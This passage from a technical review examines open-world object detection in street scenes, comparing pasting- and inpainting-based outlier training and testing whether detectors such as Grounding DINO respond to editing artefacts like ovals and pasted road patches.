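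*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) measured the effect with Mask R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, trained on 20 of COCO's 80 classes and tested on the other 60. The metric was average recall, which is the share of objects found averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. With up to 100 boxes per image, it was 22.9% after the first stage but only 10.9% after the second. An anomaly score computed for the final boxes can't recover the objects lost in the second stage. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) points out that a later stage can't identify an object that the first stage never proposed.

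The 2021 paper's remedy, LDET, also uses pasting. It cuts out the labeled objects, enlarges a small patch of the same photograph, and pastes the objects onto it. A patch that small is unlikely to contain an unlabeled object. LDET also smooths the images and the objects' edges, because otherwise the detector might use differences in sharpness to separate objects from background. Training on these images alone gave an average recall of 4.3%, worse than ordinary training. The paper's explanation is domain shift, but the detector could also have learned to detect signs of pasting, since every object in the images was pasted. When the detector also learned to outline objects in the original photographs, average recall rose to 30.8%.

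The gain was smaller on traffic scenes. LDET raised average recall from 11.1% to 14.0% for detectors trained on eight Cityscapes classes and tested on 35 classes in another street dataset. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) instead finds regions that almost certainly contain no object and uses only those as background in training. It reports that this works better than ignoring the background.

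### Good pixel scores, poor boxes

One simple approach is to draw boxes around the pixels that a segmentation model flags. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 787 real images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found and both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, with each unknown object labeled separately. Its main metric, called box AP here, is average precision for boxes, averaged over the same ten overlap thresholds.

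Mask2Anomaly has a pixel-wise AP of 93.3% on the obstacle track, but its box AP there is only 1.3%. UGainS, which combines RbA with a general segmentation model, has a box AP of 8.1%. When Nekrasov and colleagues scored object outlines instead of boxes, Mask2Anomaly reached 17.2% and UGainS reached 27.2%.

A small error in the marked region can greatly reduce the overlap between boxes. Suppose a detector marks a 20-by-20-pixel crate perfectly but adds a tail one pixel thick that extends 20 pixels to one side. The marked region still overlaps the crate by 95%, but its box is twice as wide as the crate's, so the boxes overlap by only 50%. This prediction would meet only the lowest of the ten overlap thresholds. Mask2Anomaly also misses some objects and merges others that are close together.

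### Training a detector on inpainted objects

Ilyas and colleagues train the detector itself to draw boxes around unknown objects. They add an "unknown" class to the detector and fine-tune it on street images that contain both known and inpainted objects. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, SyncOOD, which uses generated outliers to train only a small added classifier. This classifier decides whether an existing box contains a known or unknown object.

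The images come from a mostly automatic process:

1. **List.** ChatGPT names objects that are unusual for a street scene. Its list includes tapirs, penguins, helicopters, sofas and vacuum cleaners.
2. **Choose a place.** A program selects a known object to replace or a free area of road.
3. **Inpaint.** Stable Diffusion draws the object within an enlarged crop around that place. The crops measure 128, 256 or 512 pixels on a side, depending on the object's size, and the program scales them all to 512.
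4. **Check.** Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, looks for the new object in the crop and supplies its box.

The main training set has 10,702 images from nuImages, a driving dataset, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 inpainted ones. Ilyas and colleagues also edited 2,975 images from Cityscapes and 2,000 from BDD100K. They fine-tuned Grounding DINO itself and two versions of DINO-DETR, an image-only detector, one with a smaller encoder and one with a larger encoder. They stopped training early, partly to keep the detectors from overfitting to the features of synthetic objects.

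The table gives box AP in percent on the real test images. The last three detectors trained on the edited nuImages and Cityscapes images.

| Detector | Obstacle track | Anomaly track | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Text-prompted detector, no outlier training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DINO-DETR, smaller encoder | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO-DETR, larger encoder | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
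| Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Training on inpainted objects gave better results than the text-prompted detector on all three test sets, by up to 16.5 points. That detector is a strong baseline because it learned from a wide variety of labeled and captioned photographs.

Another comparison keeps the known training objects the same and has two baselines. One is a detector trained only on known classes. Ilyas and colleagues counted all of its boxes as "unknown", whatever class it had predicted. The other is VOS, which samples artificial outliers from improbable regions of the detector's feature space instead of drawing them into images.

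| Training | Obstacles found (of 557) | False boxes | Anomalies found (of 731) | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 |
| Inpainted unknown objects | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 |

On the obstacle track, the known-only detector failed silently, drawing no adequate box around three quarters of the obstacles. Training on inpainted objects raised the share found from 25% to 85%. On the anomaly track, the known-only detector found slightly more objects than the outlier-trained one, but it can only have labeled them as cars, pedestrians or other known classes. The outlier-trained detector could label them as outliers, and it drew far fewer false boxes. However, the false-box count overstates the known-only detector's errors, because it includes boxes around ordinary cars.

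Box AP on the known classes fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%. The results also suggest that a single additional class for unknown objects can generalize, contrary to a concern raised in the paper on Dream-Box, another detector trained on outliers.

### Edited regions that were not unknown

The detectors of Ilyas and colleagues, like those trained on POC's images, may still rely partly on traces of inpainting. Including inpainted objects from known classes, with their usual labels, would control for this, but POC's training images appeared to have none.

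The generator sometimes redrew the car it was supposed to replace, which accidentally produced a control, namely objects that were edited but still familiar. An earlier version of the paper kept some of these objects in the training data under their known labels. The current version restores the original pixels instead, so its training data lacks this control.

The earlier version compared several training sets using a DINO-DETR with an ImageNet-pretrained encoder and no previous training as a detector. The table gives box AP in percent.

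| Inpainted objects in training | Redrawn known objects kept | Obstacle track | Anomaly track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| In place of known objects | Yes | 32.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| In place of known objects | No | 40.0 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| On free road | No | 38.0 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| Both | Yes | 40.0 | 12.4 | 15.4 |

Without the redrawn known objects, AP rose by eight points on the obstacle track. If the redrawn objects had been protecting the detector from a harmful shortcut, AP should have fallen. But a check of 14,755 inpaintings found 341 unknown objects with the label of a known class, mostly "truck" or "trailer". A penguin labeled as a truck trains the detector to make the mistake it should avoid, and such errors could hide any benefit of the redrawn objects. The last row also includes redrawn known objects and does about as well as the best sets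 without them. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether including them helps.

The current version still has a weaker control. When Grounding DINO finds no object in an inpainted region, the program deletes the box but apparently leaves the edited pixels in the image. Training then treats the region as background, which penalizes a detector that draws a box around every edited region. The paper doesn't report the number of such regions. If Grounding DINO missed an object that was there, the same step would teach the detector to ignore it.

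Ilyas and colleagues did not train a detector on pasted objects for comparison, so their results don't show whether inpainting is better than pasting for box detectors.

### What affected the results

The kind of object mattered little. Adding the names of objects that appear in Lost and Found, such as crates, tires and pylons, to the generator's prompts changed AP on Lost and Found from 10.0% to 9.8%. PEBAL's results with a single COCO class were similarly surprising. The number of inpainted objects also mattered little for detecting obstacles. AP on the obstacle track was 49% whether a quarter or all of the training images were edited, though AP on known classes was 39.0% with a quarter edited and 34.2% with all of them edited.

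The detector's pretraining mattered more. Starting from a DINO-DETR trained on COCO, instead of only an encoder trained on ImageNet, raised AP from 40.0% to 47.0% on the obstacle track and from 12.4% to 27.0% on the anomaly track. COCO has labels for many animals and household items, so this detector had already learned to draw boxes around them.

Fine-tuning on known classes can also greatly reduce a detector's existing ability to detect obstacles. Grounding DINO had an AP of 48.3% on the obstacle track without fine-tuning. A version fine-tuned on eight known nuImages classes reached only 11.9%, and a version trained with inpainted objects reached 50.4%. The starting networks may not have been the same size. Outlier training here may largely preserve or restore what the detector learned from its original data.

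When Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO on known classes before adding inpainted objects, AP was higher on the known classes (53.7% instead of 47.5%) but lower on Lost and Found (20.6% instead of 31.0%).

Adding edited Cityscapes images to those from nuImages helped most on Lost and Found, where AP rose from 20.8% to 30.0% with the smaller DINO-DETR encoder and from 16.7% to 30.5% with the larger one. As with segmentation, training on images from a matching camera may explain part of the gain. But the current version of the paper reports 29.8% for the smaller encoder with nuImages alone, so better training data from another camera can produce a similar AP.

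### Testing text-prompted detectors with inpainted objects

Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues used inpainting only for testing in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025). They tested four open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects named in a text prompt, and Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector trained on COCO. None of the five had trained on pasted or inpainted outliers.

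They selected 179 Lost and Found images with one labeled object of at least 3,000 pixels and used inpainting to replace the object 20 times per image. The prompts combined up to four random nouns with the word "hybrid" to produce objects that no detector could have a class for. After removing failures by hand, they had 3,539 images. They made another 4,102 from nuImages using a list of unusual objects from ChatGPT.

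Grounding DINO did best. With the prompt "object" and an overlap threshold of 50%, its AUPRC was 0.65 on the real objects and 0.66 on the inpainted ones. But its average recall fell from 0.74 to 0.33, which Mütze and colleagues suggest could be due to a lack of photorealism.

Badly fitting reference boxes could also explain the drop. The boxes used for scoring belonged to the original objects, and a generated object doesn't necessarily fill the same space. If it fills 80% of the box's width and height, even a perfect prediction would overlap the reference box by only 64%, passing three of the ten thresholds and giving an average recall of 0.3. At a threshold of 50%, Grounding DINO found 86% of the real objects and 84% of the inpainted ones. At a threshold of 10%, its AUPRC was 0.68 on real objects and 0.81 on inpainted ones. It therefore seems to detect inpainted objects at least as readily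 as real ones.

Faster R-CNN detected 21% of the real objects but 62% of the inpainted ones. It may have responded to traces of the editing, or the generator may have produced shapes that are closer to COCO classes than the small boxes and toys in Lost and Found are.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Grounding DINO's AUPRC on the real objects fell from 0.65 with "object" to 0.07 with "obstacle on the street". YOLO-World, another detector, scored higher with "object on the street" (0.59) than with "object" (0.12).

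### Location and object class

Misses kept occurring in the same scenes, whatever the generator had drawn. The number of misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between four versions of the inpainted dataset, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with misses of the real objects.

Each scene always had its object in the same place, so Mütze and colleagues took several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, with random objects at random positions on the road. Grounding DINO's misses formed clusters. In some scenes where it had usually missed the object, it easily detected objects elsewhere on the road, and some easy scenes had blind spots. The blind spots moved when the team changed the scene, the detector or the prompt. They also appeared in a nuImages scene where every inpainted object was a "robot".

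These results suggest that location matters more than object class, although the team didn't measure the two effects on a common scale. Location also involves several factors, including contrast with the background. A robot may stand out against sunlit asphalt but blend into a shadow. In the Lost and Found experiment, the inpainted region always measured 100 by 130 pixels, so objects far down the road were unrealistically large.

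### White ovals, gray ovals and patches of road

Early in the project, Mütze and colleagues noticed that Grounding DINO found synthetic content rather easily. They suspected it might be responding to the editing instead of the object, and tested this in several small experiments with the prompt "object on the street".

They drew a white or gray oval over the original object in each of the 179 images. They called the ovals noise, but each had a single flat color and a sharp edge. For 16 images, they copied a piece of road from elsewhere in the scene and pasted it over the object by hand, which left a cut edge around ordinary asphalt. They also ran the detector on 21 failed inpaintings, in which the generator had removed the object and filled the space with something like the surrounding road.

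The table adds the results for real and inpainted objects with the same prompt.

| Content | Images | Found by Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| White oval | 179 | 175 (98%) |
| Gray oval | 179 | 162 (91%) |
| Real object | 179 | 162 (91%) |
| Inpainted object | 3,539 | 2,605 (74%) |
| Pasted piece of road | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Failed inpainting, no object | 21 | 0 (0%) |

Grounding DINO detected gray ovals exactly as often as real objects, and white ovals more often. It evidently does not need internal detail, texture or a recognizable class to draw a box. Mütze and colleagues concluded from the few missed ovals and the other experiments that the content matters as well as the edges.

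The pieces of road are a better test of whether a detector responds to sharp edges, because little besides their cut outline distinguishes them. Grounding DINO missed 15 of 16, even though it was probably running at the same setting that produced about 11 false boxes per image on the real images. (The appendix doesn't state the setting for these tests.) In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues likewise found that their detectors ignored patches copied within the same photograph.

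An oval differs from a piece of road mainly in its contrast with the asphalt and its smooth, closed shape. A cut edge therefore seems to matter when it separates two clearly different surfaces, as the edges of most real objects do. A white oval on a road could be a plate or a plastic bag, so drawing a box around it isn't clearly an error. The team didn't test an oval with a blurred outline, which would show how much the sharpness of the edge contributes.

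The failed inpaintings suggest that the generator's texture alone does not trigger the detector. But with only 21 images, the true detection rate could be as high as about 13%. The result also supports Ilyas and colleagues' checking step, which depends on Grounding DINO detecting nothing in an empty inpainted region.

In a final test, the team replaced unusually bright pixels in the inpainted objects with the average color of the surroundings. Grounding DINO's confidence mostly stayed about the same or rose in the examples they examined, though they give no counts. Excess brightness therefore probably didn't make those objects easy to find.

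Grounding DINO had not been trained on pasted outliers, so these results don't show how such training affects a detector. They do show that a detector can respond strongly to a sharp, high-contrast shape without having learned a shortcut from pasting. Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO on inpainted objects and could have tested it on the ovals, pieces of road and failed inpaintings before and after fine-tuning, but they report no such test.
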